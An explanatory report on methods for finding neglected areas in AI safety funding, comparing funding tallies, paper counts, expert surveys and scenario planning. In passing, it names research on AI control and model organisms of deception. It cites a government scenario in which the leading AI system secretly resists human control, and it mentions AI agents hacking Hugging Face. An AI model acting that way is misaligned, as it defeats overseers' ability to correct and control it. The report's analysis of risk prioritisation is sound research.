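The research organisation Rethink Priorities commissioned Michael Dickens to look for neglected projects in AI safety. In three months, he wrote a report covering 34 areas of interest and 77 organisations. Its main finding is that too few people work on getting safety policies adopted, for instance by drafting bills or talking to legislators. According to "quick estimates" in the executive summary, which Rethink Priorities prepared, such work receives less than a tenth as much funding as research.

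That figure is rough. Dickens writes that he made no serious attempt to measure the two amounts, but his sense is that research gets much more. He cites a headcount by Jason Green-Lowe, who used LinkedIn data to estimate that there are three governance researchers for every governance advocate. That ratio is much lower, but it leaves out technical researchers. If money is proportional to staff, the two estimates agree as long as there are more than seven technical researchers per advocate. That would not be surprising, since Dickens believes technical research is considerably better funded than policy work.

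His lists of organisations also show how much a count depends on what qualifies. He names seven groups that talk to policymakers about existential risk from AI, but says some have the equivalent of one full-time person or less doing it. He knows of one organisation pushing directly for an international AI treaty and five more whose ultimate goal is a treaty, so either one or six would be a reasonable count of treaty groups.

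Rethink Priorities had asked for a broad review of the field, but Dickens says he did something narrower. He first picked two areas, advocacy about existential risk from AI and ways to make advanced AI go well for animals, and looked for projects only within them. He set aside digital minds, misuse, gradual disempowerment and several other problems, even though he considers them more neglected than misalignment (the risk that AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend). He says some enormous issues have only one person in the world working on them.

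He left these problems out because he doubted anyone could solve them in time. He saw little point in starting now if transformative AI can help with them, and too few years left if it can't. He admits the decision deserved much more attention than he gave it. The report is still useful to someone who already favours either of his two areas, but it is not evidence that the field's largest gaps lie there.

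### Counts of papers

Papers are easier to count than money because anyone can repeat the search. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It assigns each paper to the best-fitting of eleven categories, drawn from existing research agendas and expert advice.

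Work on improving the human feedback that companies use to train models accounted for 39% of the papers. Another 24% were about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to translate a model's weights into concepts people can understand. No papers were about multi-agent safety, which concerns interactions between AI systems, or control, which means techniques for limiting the harm a model can do even if it has goals its developer did not intend.

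Delaney and colleagues then asked whether companies would work on the categories with few or no papers themselves, to protect their reputations, comply with regulation or make their products more useful. They found three such categories where companies' incentives seemed unlikely to grow stronger: multi-agent safety; safety by design, which includes formal proofs that a system will behave in certain ways; and "model organisms" of misalignment, which are simple demonstrations of deception and similar behaviour on which researchers can test remedies. Control had no papers but was not among the three, presumably because they expected companies to have more reason to work on it later. Considering incentives in this way is better than treating every category without papers as an opportunity.

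The results here also depend on how the categories are drawn. The model organisms category had one paper, so it looked almost empty. Merging it with the related categories of honesty and power-seeking, which had three papers each, would have produced a category with seven papers, or 9% of the total.

Mistakes in the search can also create gaps. A bug in the code excluded relevant papers from the first version of the study, which Delaney and colleagues corrected in September 2024. Their map is now mainly of historical interest. Google DeepMind, for example, has since joined other funders in a funding call of up to $10 million for research on multi-agent safety.

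More recent studies count safety papers across machine learning as a whole, but their counts differ. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) classified 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. The number on safety rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) counted more than 2,000 safety papers in 2025 at an overlapping set of conferences, about 12% of the total.

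Much of the difference between the two counts probably comes from their definitions of safety. Silva gave a language model written definitions and had it put each paper in one class. The safety class covered work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Papers on discrimination went under ethics, and papers on the robustness of narrower systems went under reliability. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched titles and abstracts for keywords, and their safety topics included discrimination, toxic content and factual errors. Silva's narrower count is more useful to a funder worried about advanced AI. Its trend is also more informative than its level, because the same definitions apply to every year. The number of safety papers grew about 38-fold while the total number of papers roughly tripled.

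Chalkidis and Søgaard used their count to look for a risk that few papers address, and found one in harm to users' thinking and mental health. Only ten of some 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with it, and none concerned deskilling, the loss of abilities that people hand over to AI. A keyword search can miss papers that use other words. Chalkidis and Søgaard also say that deskilling and addiction to AI have both received considerable attention elsewhere in academia and in the media, so the shortage they found is of technical work at AI conferences. They suggest that it persists partly because such harms are hard to detect in a single conversation, and partly because companies have no obvious financial reason to encourage people to use their products less.

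### Counts of frameworks and laws

The average classification in the AI Risk Repository covers 8 of the 24 subdomains and the most thorough covers 19, so a risk's absence from any one list means little. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), version 4 added nine documents and brought the number of risks above 1,700.

A risk can be mentioned often even when few people work on it. Slattery and colleagues found that 41% of the documents they analysed mentioned a subdomain that covers both concentrated power and the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. Yet 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working on AI-driven concentration of power. The subdomain is broader than the problem 80,000 Hours had in mind, but adding a risk to a list also takes almost no effort.

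Laws and standards are more direct evidence of action on AI risks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance* uses a language model to sort more than 1,000 governance documents by the risks they cover. Most of the documents come from the United States, and the researchers have not finished checking the sorting for accuracy.

A document can also mention a risk without requiring anyone to do anything about it. In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 governance instruments on how far they address each of 29 risks. A score of 0 meant that an instrument ignored the risk, and 3 meant that it contained both measures and a way to enforce them. The average score was 0.64, and the instruments left economic and societal risks almost entirely unaddressed. By contrast, socioeconomic and environmental harms are the most widely covered domain in the repository, appearing in 76%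 of documents. This suggests that many people have described these harms but few rules deal with them, though Franklin's scores are one person's judgement and the two sets of categories do not match exactly.

### Work and money outside the counts

None of these counts includes what AI companies spend on their own safety research. Published papers are a partial substitute, but companies have reasons to keep some results private, since competitors could copy them and attackers could learn how to get around a defence. A philanthropist might therefore pay for work that a company has already done. Including company spending can also mislead. Dickens believes that AI companies' policy work consists mostly of opposing safety regulation. If so, adding that spending to a map's "policy" cell would make the cell look well funded, even though much of the money paid for work against what the philanthropist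 wanted.

Charitable grants can be missing from the record too. Coefficient Giving's public database omits a $160 million grant that Coefficient announced in July 2026 to an organisation named Resolution. That grant is larger than the expected 2026 giving of each funder in the table except the top three. The database also omits more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Anyone who relied on the database alone could see a gap in an area that Coefficient had just funded heavily.

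A tally gives good and bad work the same weight and can hide a shortage of one kind of evidence within a crowded field. Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, and that only 11% mention direct harms to society, compared with 78% of ethics papers. A funder might therefore find that an area with hundreds of papers still needs studies of how AI systems affect people.

Silva's data also show that a count of safety papers can miss relevant work done under another name. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none makes it central, so a map of safety research would show racial harm as an empty cell. But the full set contains 254 papers that focus on race, 55% of which appeared at three ethics conferences. Silva argues that the prevailing definition of safety excludes harm to Black people, not that nobody studies it. Still, those 254 papers are only 0.4% of the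 full set.

A map of present spending can go out of date quickly when new donors arrive. The seven co-founders of Anthropic have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At the company's February 2026 valuation, these pledges were worth nearly $38 billion, about twenty times the total of the 2026 column. If a tenth of that went to AI safety over ten years, it would add about $380 million a year. But the pledges are not legally binding, the donors may prefer other causes, and promised money does not always arrive. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the bulletin's compilers report that this seems not to have happened and that the promise is no longer on the fund's website.

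## What can surveys of experts tell a funder?

A landscape map shows how much attention a risk receives, but a funder also needs to know how important the risk is and whether more work would reduce it. Where data are lacking, funders often ask specialists. Collecting their judgements in a structured way is called expert elicitation. The structure matters because the answers depend on whom the organisers ask, how they word the questions and how often they ask.

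### Surveys, Delphi studies and horizon scans

In a one-off survey, the organisers write a list of options, define their terms, test the questions on a few people and send out the questionnaire once. They then average the answers. Such a survey is cheap and can cover a long list, and respondents cannot influence one another. But if two respondents read a question differently, the averages won't show it.

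The Delphi method repeats a survey over several rounds. Between rounds, the organisers show participants the group's anonymised answers and reasons, and everyone may revise their own answers. People who misread a definition can correct themselves, and nobody has to contradict a famous colleague in public. The method suits a short list of contentious questions, because each round takes time and some participants drop out. Closer agreement in the last round doesn't prove accuracy, since people may just have moved towards the average.

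Both methods usually start from a list, so neither is much good at finding risks that aren't on it. In a horizon scan, participants first propose developments that few people have noticed. The organisers merge duplicates, then the participants score the proposals for novelty and likely importance, discuss the highest scorers and score those again. The result is a short list of things to investigate, but no estimate of what funding would achieve. Because the scoring favours novelty, a scan can also overlook familiar problems that nobody is working on.

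### Early surveys for AI funders

Coefficient Giving commissioned one of the earlier surveys in this field, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* (2023). The survey defines an intermediate goal as one more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular project. According to Rethink Priorities' *Publications* page, the team sent the survey to 229people it had reason to think knew about AI governance from a longtermist point of view, which gives great weight to the distant future. Readers have to request access to a summary of the results, which may suit the funder that commissioned the survey, but other funders cannot easily check the answers or compare them with later ones.

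In the same year, *New Survey*, by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reported the views of 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society on how companies should manage risk. The experts overwhelmingly supported many practices, including risk assessments before a model's release and audits by outsiders. These findings help someone drafting a standard more than they help a funder, who has to choose between good ideas and learns little from the popularity of most of them.

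### Ranking 105 research areas

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, set out to rank areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided this research into 105 areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, they invited 515 researchers to rate the areas. Many of those invited had written the papers that served as examples of each area. Only 53, about one in ten, gave ratings. Respondents picked the broad categories that matched their expertise and could skip anything unfamiliar. On average, each person rated about ten areas and each area received about five assessments.

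Respondents rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The first, on importance, was that solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. The second, on tractability, was that about $10 million of extra, targeted spending over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

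| Research area | Importance (number of ratings) | Tractability (number of ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
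| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for cyberattack skills | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Respondents clearly preferred practical testing and monitoring to theory. Research on the mathematics of why deep learning works ranked near the bottom. Every area on interactions between AI systems ranked in the top 30.

Small changes in the ratings could change the order of the areas. Only three people rated the top area's importance, and all gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 3, the average would have been 4.33 and its promise about 18.4, which would have put it sixth. Testing for hidden abilities, the actual sixth, had 16 ratings on each question, the most of any area. Lowering one of its importance ratings by two points would reduce its promise by only about half a point, but the scores are so close that this would still drop it to joint eighth.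 A funder can reasonably conclude from the survey that these respondents wanted more testing of dangerous capabilities, but it has no good reason to prefer the first area to the sixth.

Multiplying the scores also makes them look more exact than they are. A 5 for importance means that a respondent strongly agrees that work in an area would significantly reduce severe harm. The score doesn't measure the size of the reduction, so two areas could both score 5 even if one would prevent a hundred times as much harm as the other. Unlike points on the 80,000 Hours scale, points of agreement don't represent a fixed multiple. The promise score also leaves out the chance that research does harm. One respondent worried that work in the top-ranked area could help people build more dangerous systems.

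The survey is least informative about the areas with the fewest specialists. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 of the 105 areas out of the ranking because they had too few ratings. Some of those areas may be unimportant, but a neglected area is also likely to have few people qualified to rate it. Respondents proposed 16 research directions that were not on the list, so the survey also served as a small horizon scan. It did not cover policy work, so it cannot help a funder choose between testing models and, say, preparing governments for an emergency.

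### Important, but not for $10 million

O'Brien and colleagues highlighted eight areas (the detailed table adds a ninth) that respondents considered important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. Most of the eight are about security, such as controlling who can access a model, protecting its weights and checking the hardware and software it runs on for tampering. The others are about understanding how models reason and extracting the knowledge they contain.

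Controlling access had the widest gap between importance (4.75) and tractability (2.75). But only two of the areas averaged below 3, the neutral point on the scale, for tractability. Respondents were mostly undecided about whether $10 million would help.

IAPS concluded that these areas probably need coordinated programmes costing more than $10 million over two to five years. That is plausible, since security engineering often has large fixed costs. But nobody asked the respondents about a larger sum, so a funder cannot tell from their answers whether $100 million would solve a problem or whether no amount of money would solve it soon.

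### The missing question about neglect

The respondents were not asked how much money each area already received, but IAPS's *Expert Survey* page describes dangerous-capability testing, oversight tools and multi-agent work as "currently undercapitalized relative to risk". The evidence for this is weak. Only five of the 31 respondents who favoured work on anticipating dangerous capabilities wrote that a lack of funding for top talent was the main bottleneck. O'Brien and colleagues also note that AI companies, specialist non-profits and government institutes already test for dangerous capabilities. Coefficient Giving had given $25 million for tests of AI agents on realistic tasks.

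Dividing each promise score by current spending to adjust for neglect may count neglect twice, because respondents judged the effect of a fixed sum, not a proportional increase. An extra $10 million doubles a $10 million field but adds only 2.5% to a $400 million one, so respondents who knew that an area had little money already had a reason to rate it as more tractable. Others may not have considered spending, so it is unclear how much the scores already reflect neglect.

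It is safer to compare the ranking with a landscape map and look for areas that stand out on both, such as multi-agent safety. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on it from three leading AI companies, and this survey's respondents rated every part of it highly. The two results together make a better case than either alone, though the map covers 2024 and funders have since put money into the area.

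### A Delphi study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study by a team at MIT and the University of Queensland, is the most thorough recent attempt to rank the risks themselves. The team recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to rate risks in the 24 categories of the AI Risk Repository. The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, the experts could revise their ratings after seeing charts of the group's answers, anonymous comments and AI-written summaries of those comments. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

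For each risk within their expertise, the experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments take no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Saeri and colleagues kept that description short on purpose, so different experts may have imagined quite different policies.

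Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%, and all 24 stayed above 5%. The table shows those five and the other risks that ranked in the top five for average severity.

| Risk | Experts in this area | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
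|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | above 10% | 11% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | above 10% | 12% |

These samples are far larger than those in the IAPS survey, but the order near the top is still uncertain. The average severity of the top five risks ranges only from 3.44 to 3.49 on the five-point scale. The 95% interval around the 18% estimate for power centralisation runs from 12% to 25%. The interval for false information runs from 9% to 18%, so the true figure could be below the 10% line. Environmental harm, one of the five risks that remain after mitigation, was rated by the fewest experts.

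The categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons and cyberattacks, so a funder who budgeted for each separately might pay twice to prevent the same event. Competitive dynamics, a race in which companies or countries release unsafe systems, does harm mostly by making other risks worse. In *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Burnham quotes Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, calling it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks".

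Competitive dynamics drops by about ten percentage points from one scenario to the other, and misalignment by eight. These drops may partly reflect how tractable each risk is, but risks that start higher also have further to fall, and Saeri and colleagues say their design cannot separate this effect from a belief that mitigation works better for some risks. They did not ask about the cost of mitigation or about current spending. Slattery is working on an index that compares what experts recommend with what AI companies, other businesses and regulators do, which would come closer to measuring neglect.

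The experts also rated who is most exposed to each risk and who is responsible for dealing with it. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. These ratings may be as useful to a funder as the severity ranking, because a risk is likely to stay neglected when the people who could reduce it are not the ones it harms.

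Agreement among the experts varied a lot. For ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, consensus required at least 90% of answers to fall within one point of the median, and a majority to fall exactly on it. (The main text sets that majority at over 60%, the supplement at over 50%.) When the median answer was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings of organisations and groups met the standard. When it was "moderately vulnerable", only 14% did. Saeri and colleagues set no consensus rule for severity, and the experts disagreed most about how much probability to give the worst outcomes. They disagreed more about risks without historical precedents, such as misalignment and power centralisation, than about risks like cybercrime.

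Average estimates don't show how much experts disagree. Suppose eight of ten experts give a risk a 3% chance of causing catastrophe and two give it 40%. The mean is 10.4%, so the risk passes the 10% mark even though most of the group thinks catastrophe is very unlikely.

AI welfare was on the list too, but the ratings are almost no evidence of its importance. The harm scale had no column for harm to AI systems, so the experts were supposed to adapt the column for human and civil rights. Several commented that their ratings reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues left the topic out of their main figures and warned against reading its low score as a judgement that it doesn't matter.

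### What counts as a catastrophe

In this study, an outcome was catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a comparable disaster such as the global collapse of democracy. "A 10% chance of catastrophe" therefore doesn't necessarily mean a 10% chance of something close to the end of civilisation, though it sounds that way. An expert could give 10% for one risk by thinking about deaths and 10% for another by thinking about financial losses.

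Some of these outcomes are worse than others. Equating $100 billion with a million deaths values each death at $100,000, while US regulators usually value preventing a death at several million dollars. Saeri and colleagues admit that some of their anchors may not be equivalent, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, power centralisation deserves more weight, relative to a risk whose catastrophes would mostly be financial, than its 18% implies.

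The study's financial threshold for a catastrophe was originally $10 billion. The team raised it to $100 billion after people who tested the questionnaire pointed out that some AI risks already cost more than $10 billion each year. Suppose an expert thought losses from AI-enabled fraud had a 90% chance of exceeding $10 billion over five years and a 10% chance of exceeding $100 billion. The same beliefs would give a reported risk of catastrophe of 90% under the old definition and 10% under the new one. The change also left a gap in the scale, because a $50 billion loss is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

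It was also unclear how to count the losses. One expert wrote that discrimination by AI systems would be hard to keep below $20 billion a year with pragmatic measures alone. Over five years that adds up to $100 billion, which would count as catastrophic if losses accumulate, but only as severe, or in the gap, if they don't. Another expert asked whether harm meant all the harm AI systems do or only the extra harm compared with a world without AI. Funders usually care about the extra harm, and a biased medical formula may cause deaths but still do better than the alternative.

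Estimates can change greatly with the threshold for a catastrophe. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a long-range forecasting exercise, set the threshold at about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues report that estimates from such tournaments for the period to 2030 range from 0.01% to 0.35%. The Delphi panel's estimate of 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is more than sixty times the top of that range. Both can be reasonable, since a $100 billion loss is far more likely than the death of a tenth of humanity.

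The response format may also have pushed the estimates up. Experts distributed 100 points across five levels, so an expert who had no idea and divided the points evenly would give every risk a 20% chance of catastrophe. This might help explain why no risk fell below 5%, not even exposure to toxic content. Saeri and colleagues describe their 10% line as a point of reference, not an objective threshold, and say small changes to the scale could move individual risks across it. They still argue that many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. That argument is much stronger if the catastrophe is a million deaths than if it is a financial loss of $100 billion.

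A reader also cannot add the 18 risks together, because the same event could belong to several categories and the same conditions could cause several events. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. But the study implies only that the combined chance is at least as high as that of the largest single risk.

### Who answers

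People who worry about AI are probably more willing to answer a survey about its dangers. About 90% of the researchers invited to the IAPS survey did not take part. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team could track 826 direct invitations and referrals, which produced 163 participants, or 20%. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. Of those who gave a region, 79% were in North America or Europe. Only nine participants worked at leading AI companies and twelve in government. According to the study, the panel also included risk managers from financial services, a group that surveys of AI researchers usually miss.

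Both teams asked people to rate only what they knew about, which gives better-informed answers but also lets specialists promote their own field. Of the 53 respondents to the IAPS survey, 52 gave at least one area high marks for both importance and tractability. O'Brien and colleagues interpret this as broad optimism, but it would also be expected if researchers were rating whether their own specialism matters and deserves $10 million. Because the answers were anonymous, nobody can test which explanation is right. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that future surveys record each respondent's field and include it in the analysis.

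The MIT study allows a partial check on whether experts overrate the risks in their own areas. Experts rated the severity of risks in their areas, and all 272 could also choose up to three of the 24 risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5%, and both also scored high for severity. But overreliance on AI came eighth for concern and twentieth for severity. Specialists rated this risk low while the whole panel worried about it, which is the opposite of what self-promotion would produce. The two questions differed in other ways, so this does not rule out bias elsewhere.

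A larger sample helps when there are only three ratings, but it doesn't correct for a skewed group of respondents. If everyone in a small community reads the same papers, surveying more of them mostly measures the same opinion more precisely. O'Brien and colleagues note that the high marks for dangerous-capability testing in their survey agree with the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues. Some of the same people may have answered both surveys, so this agreement may be weaker evidence than agreement between two independent samples.

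### How well experts forecast AI

Anyone who relies on experts' probabilities needs to know how accurate their forecasts have been. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because a generalist would struggle to tell 24 technical risks apart. They accept that specialists may be worse calibrated, meaning that events they call 10% likely may not happen about 10% of the time. They cite research on long-range forecasting, including the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which shows that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Superforecasters are people with unusually good forecasting records, mostly on questions resolved within a year or two.

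A funder cannot easily tell which group to believe. Forecasters with a good record on elections and oil prices may not do as well on a technology without precedent, and specialists may have entered the field because they were already alarmed. Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, but forecasters can break a distant question into nearer ones, as they do in conditional trees, and check the early answers.

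Forecasts of AI progress are easier to examine, and they have been unstable. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Fourteen months earlier, it had asked about 700 people mostly identical questions. Between the surveys, the expected wait for human-level AI shortened by one to five decades, depending on the question. The later survey drew on six conferences instead of two, which may account for some of the change. But a good estimate of a distant date should not move by decades in little more than a year. The shorter wait suggests that AI had improved faster than many researchers expected.

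If experts still underestimate progress, they will also underestimate five-year risks that depend on very capable systems. Specialists also tend to give high probabilities to extreme outcomes, which pushes their risk estimates up. These errors could partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect this for every risk. The ratings also become outdated. The IAPS survey closed in March 2025, and within months O'Brien and colleagues said it had missed new problems raised by models that reason at length before answering. The MIT panel finished before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which might have changed some ratings of loss of control.

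Saeri and colleagues report that their panel's estimates are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms. If the experts overstated every risk tenfold, the ranking would stay the same, but the case for spending on AI risks at all would weaken. The error probably varies from risk to risk, though. Experts can base estimates for cybercrime on past cases, but they have almost none for misalignment and power centralisation, so the probabilities that most need checking are for the kinds of risk that funders of advanced AI work care about most.

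## How do scenarios expose risks that no one is preparing for?

A funder can also use scenarios to look for gaps without relying on experts' probabilities. A scenario is an internally consistent account of how the future could go, which people use to test plans and not as a forecast. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues for using scenarios alongside forecasts because neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions, which makes it hard for people in AI governance to choose between medium-term options.

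Planners first pick the drivers, the forces that matter most and are hardest to predict. They combine different outcomes of these drivers into a few consistent futures and ask what people would need to have ready in each. Then they compare those needs with the work under way. If a need appears in several futures and nobody is working on it, it is a candidate gap.

### The two-by-two matrix

The simplest technique combines two drivers, each with two possible outcomes, to produce four scenarios. For example, planners might choose the speed of AI progress and relations between governments. The entries below are illustrative.

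| | Governments cooperate | Governments compete |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress is slow | Shared safety standards; response plans for AI incidents | Defences against state cyberattacks; response plans for AI incidents |
| AI progress is fast | Verified limits on the largest training runs; response plans for AI incidents | Ways to de-escalate a crisis; response plans for AI incidents |

Response plans appear in all four futures, and every other need appears in only one. The funder would then check who is writing such plans. Somani and colleagues found gaps in emergency preparedness, so the plans would go on the list of candidates. The funder would still need to score them, because a need can appear in every future and be minor.

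The drivers largely determine what the exercise can find. Neither driver here concerns the moral status of AI systems, so work on AI welfare could not have appeared in any cell. The matrix also assumes all four combinations are possible. If fast progress would make governments too suspicious of one another to cooperate, the bottom-left cell describes a future that cannot happen.

### Morphological analysis

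Morphological analysis handles more drivers. Planners list several outcomes for each, write out every combination and delete those that contradict themselves. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* used a version of this method in 2023. Its successor, the same office's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), explains how the team did it.

The team chose five uncertainties: AI capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics. Each had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. The team then checked each pair of outcomes from different uncertainties to see whether they could coexist. This took 40 comparisons, and each incompatible pair ruled out the eight combinations that contained it. Thirteen combinations made the shortlist, and experts chose the five they found most diverse and informative.

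In its notes on the Convergence post, BlueDot Impact gives the example of ten parameters with five possible values each, which produce 9,765,625 scenarios. Checking every pair of values would take 1,125 judgements, which is tedious but possible. That would usually still leave far too many scenarios, so planners also drop values that seem unlikely, mild or irrelevant to their own organisation.

Leaving out unlikely values and pairs that look contradictory can hide risks, because an unlikely value may be the one nobody has prepared for and a pair that looks contradictory may only be unfamiliar. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be more widely used, although restricted access or legal barriers could prevent this. A funder who relied on its five scenarios could overlook a future in which a few organisations keep very capable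 systems mostly to themselves, which matters a great deal to anyone worried about concentration of power.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making starts from a plan and uses a computer to search for futures in which the plan fails. Lempert and Popper trace it to their work at RAND in the early 1990s, when one was studying climate change and the other was studying eastern Europe's move from communism to market economies.

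*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND tested a southern California water agency's 2005 plan. The plan relied on using much more groundwater and recycled water, and ignored climate change. RAND modelled the region's water supply and ran the plan through 200 futures with different assumptions about the climate, costs and the agency's ability to carry out the plan. A run counted as a failure if the plan and any water shortages together cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate.

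The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures. A statistical search for what the failures had in common showed that three of the six uncertain factors explained most of them, but only in combination: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it seeping into the aquifers, and a larger-than-expected effect of climate change on imported water.

RAND next tested revised plans. In one, the agency would keep its original investments but compare projected supply and demand every five years, and take corrective action if the gap passed a set threshold. This reduced the failures to about 30. The agency eventually chose a version that also expanded recycling and the storage of water from wet years. That version failed in 25 scenarios.

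The analysts chose which assumptions to vary and how far, so the original plan's 120 failures do not mean that it had a 60% chance of failing. The useful result is the set of conditions under which the plan fails. A funder could search for such conditions across a whole field's plans. If one set of conditions caused most of them to fail, the funder would have found a risk that nobody was preparing for.

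*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a proposal for a software project or consultancy, rates exploratory modeling for AI governance five stars out of five for neglectedness because its author knows of no one doing it. The proposal describes ordinary scenario planning as too coarse for the number of ways events could combine. It lists three moves China might make against Taiwan and four things that might then happen to Taiwan's chip factories, which makes 12 combinations before any other government has responded.

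The proposal rates tractability just as highly, because the method has worked elsewhere. That seems too optimistic. RAND had a reliable process to simulate because hydrologists broadly agree on how rain becomes water supply, whereas people who study loss of control disagree about how it would happen. Analysts could run several rival models, but a plan that survived all of them might still fail for a reason that none included. The proposal also warns that think tanks using versions of the same model would share its blind spots. A first attempt would probably do better with a narrow problem such as chip supply.

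### A regret table

Once planners have a few scenarios, they still have to choose what to do. Suppose a funder can pay for one of three projects and has estimated how much good each would do in three scenarios. The number in brackets is the project's regret, which is how much less good it would do than the best project for that scenario.

| Option | Slow progress | Steady progress | Take-off | Average payoff | Largest regret |
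|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 (0) | 2 (3) | 1 (8) | 5.3 | 8 |
| B | 6 (7) | 5 (0) | 4 (5) | 5.0 | 7 |
| C | 1 (12) | 3 (2) | 9 (0) | 4.3 | 12 |

A funder who weights the scenarios equally picks A, which has the highest average, while one who wants to minimise the largest regret picks B.

Equal weighting assumes that the three scenarios are equally likely, so the result depends on how the planners happened to divide up the future. Suppose they split take-off into two scenarios, one led by a company and one by a government, with the same payoffs in both. The averages over the four scenarios are then 4.25 for A, 4.75 for B and 5.5 for C. C has the highest average, even though the planners have no new information.

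Minimising the largest regret avoids that problem, because duplicating a scenario leaves the largest regret unchanged. But the rule gives a one-in-a-thousand scenario as much influence as a near-certain one. Its choice between two options can also depend on whether a third is available. If C is impossible, the best available payoff in the take-off scenario falls from 9 to 4. A's largest regret drops to 3 while B's stays at 7, so under this rule the funder should switch from B to A, even though the payoffs of A and B haven't changed.

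People often call an option robust if it comes close enough to the best in most scenarios, but the funder has to define "close enough" with a number. If the funder accepts a regret of up to 7, B passes in all three scenarios, and A and C each pass in only two. With a limit of 3, B passes in only one, and A and C still pass in two.

It may help more to ask what the funder would have to believe to choose A over B. A beats B on average whenever slow progress has more than a 30% chance, however the remaining probability is split between the other two scenarios. Colleagues who disagree about the exact probability may still agree on whether it is above or below 30%. If they don't, they know which question to study, and the value of studying it depends on whether the answer would change the grant. The funder could also divide its money among the projects. All of these methods treat the payoffs as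 known, which is optimistic for AI risks.

### What AI scenarios have turned up

The Government Office for Science updated its AI scenarios in June 2026. The update describes five futures for 2030 and scores six uncertainties from 1 to 5, with job losses now separate from AI adoption. In Slow Burn, progress slows and AI causes less disruption than expected. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost every cognitive task, and the leading system secretly resists human control. The office gives no probabilities and leaves out any new action by the UK government, so that officials can test their own policies against each future.

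Some needs appear at both extremes. In both Slow Burn and Take-Off, many young people rely on AI companions instead of friends. Chalkidis and Søgaard found few technical papers on this kind of harm, so the problem meets both tests for a candidate gap, at least within technical research.

In the Transformation Economy scenario, AI systems are fairly secure, scoring 4 out of 5, and generally do what their operators intend. Yet they replace large numbers of office workers, and people overrule their recommendations less and less often. A funder who equated safety with obedient AI systems would regard this future as a success and see no reason to prepare for it.

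The Department of Health and Social Care adapted three of the five scenarios to test its own plans. It assumed AI would be very capable and dropped the two scenarios in which progress slows, because it thought the important question was how the health system would use advanced AI. This kept the exercise manageable, but meant it could not reveal plans that would fail if AI turned out to be less capable than expected.

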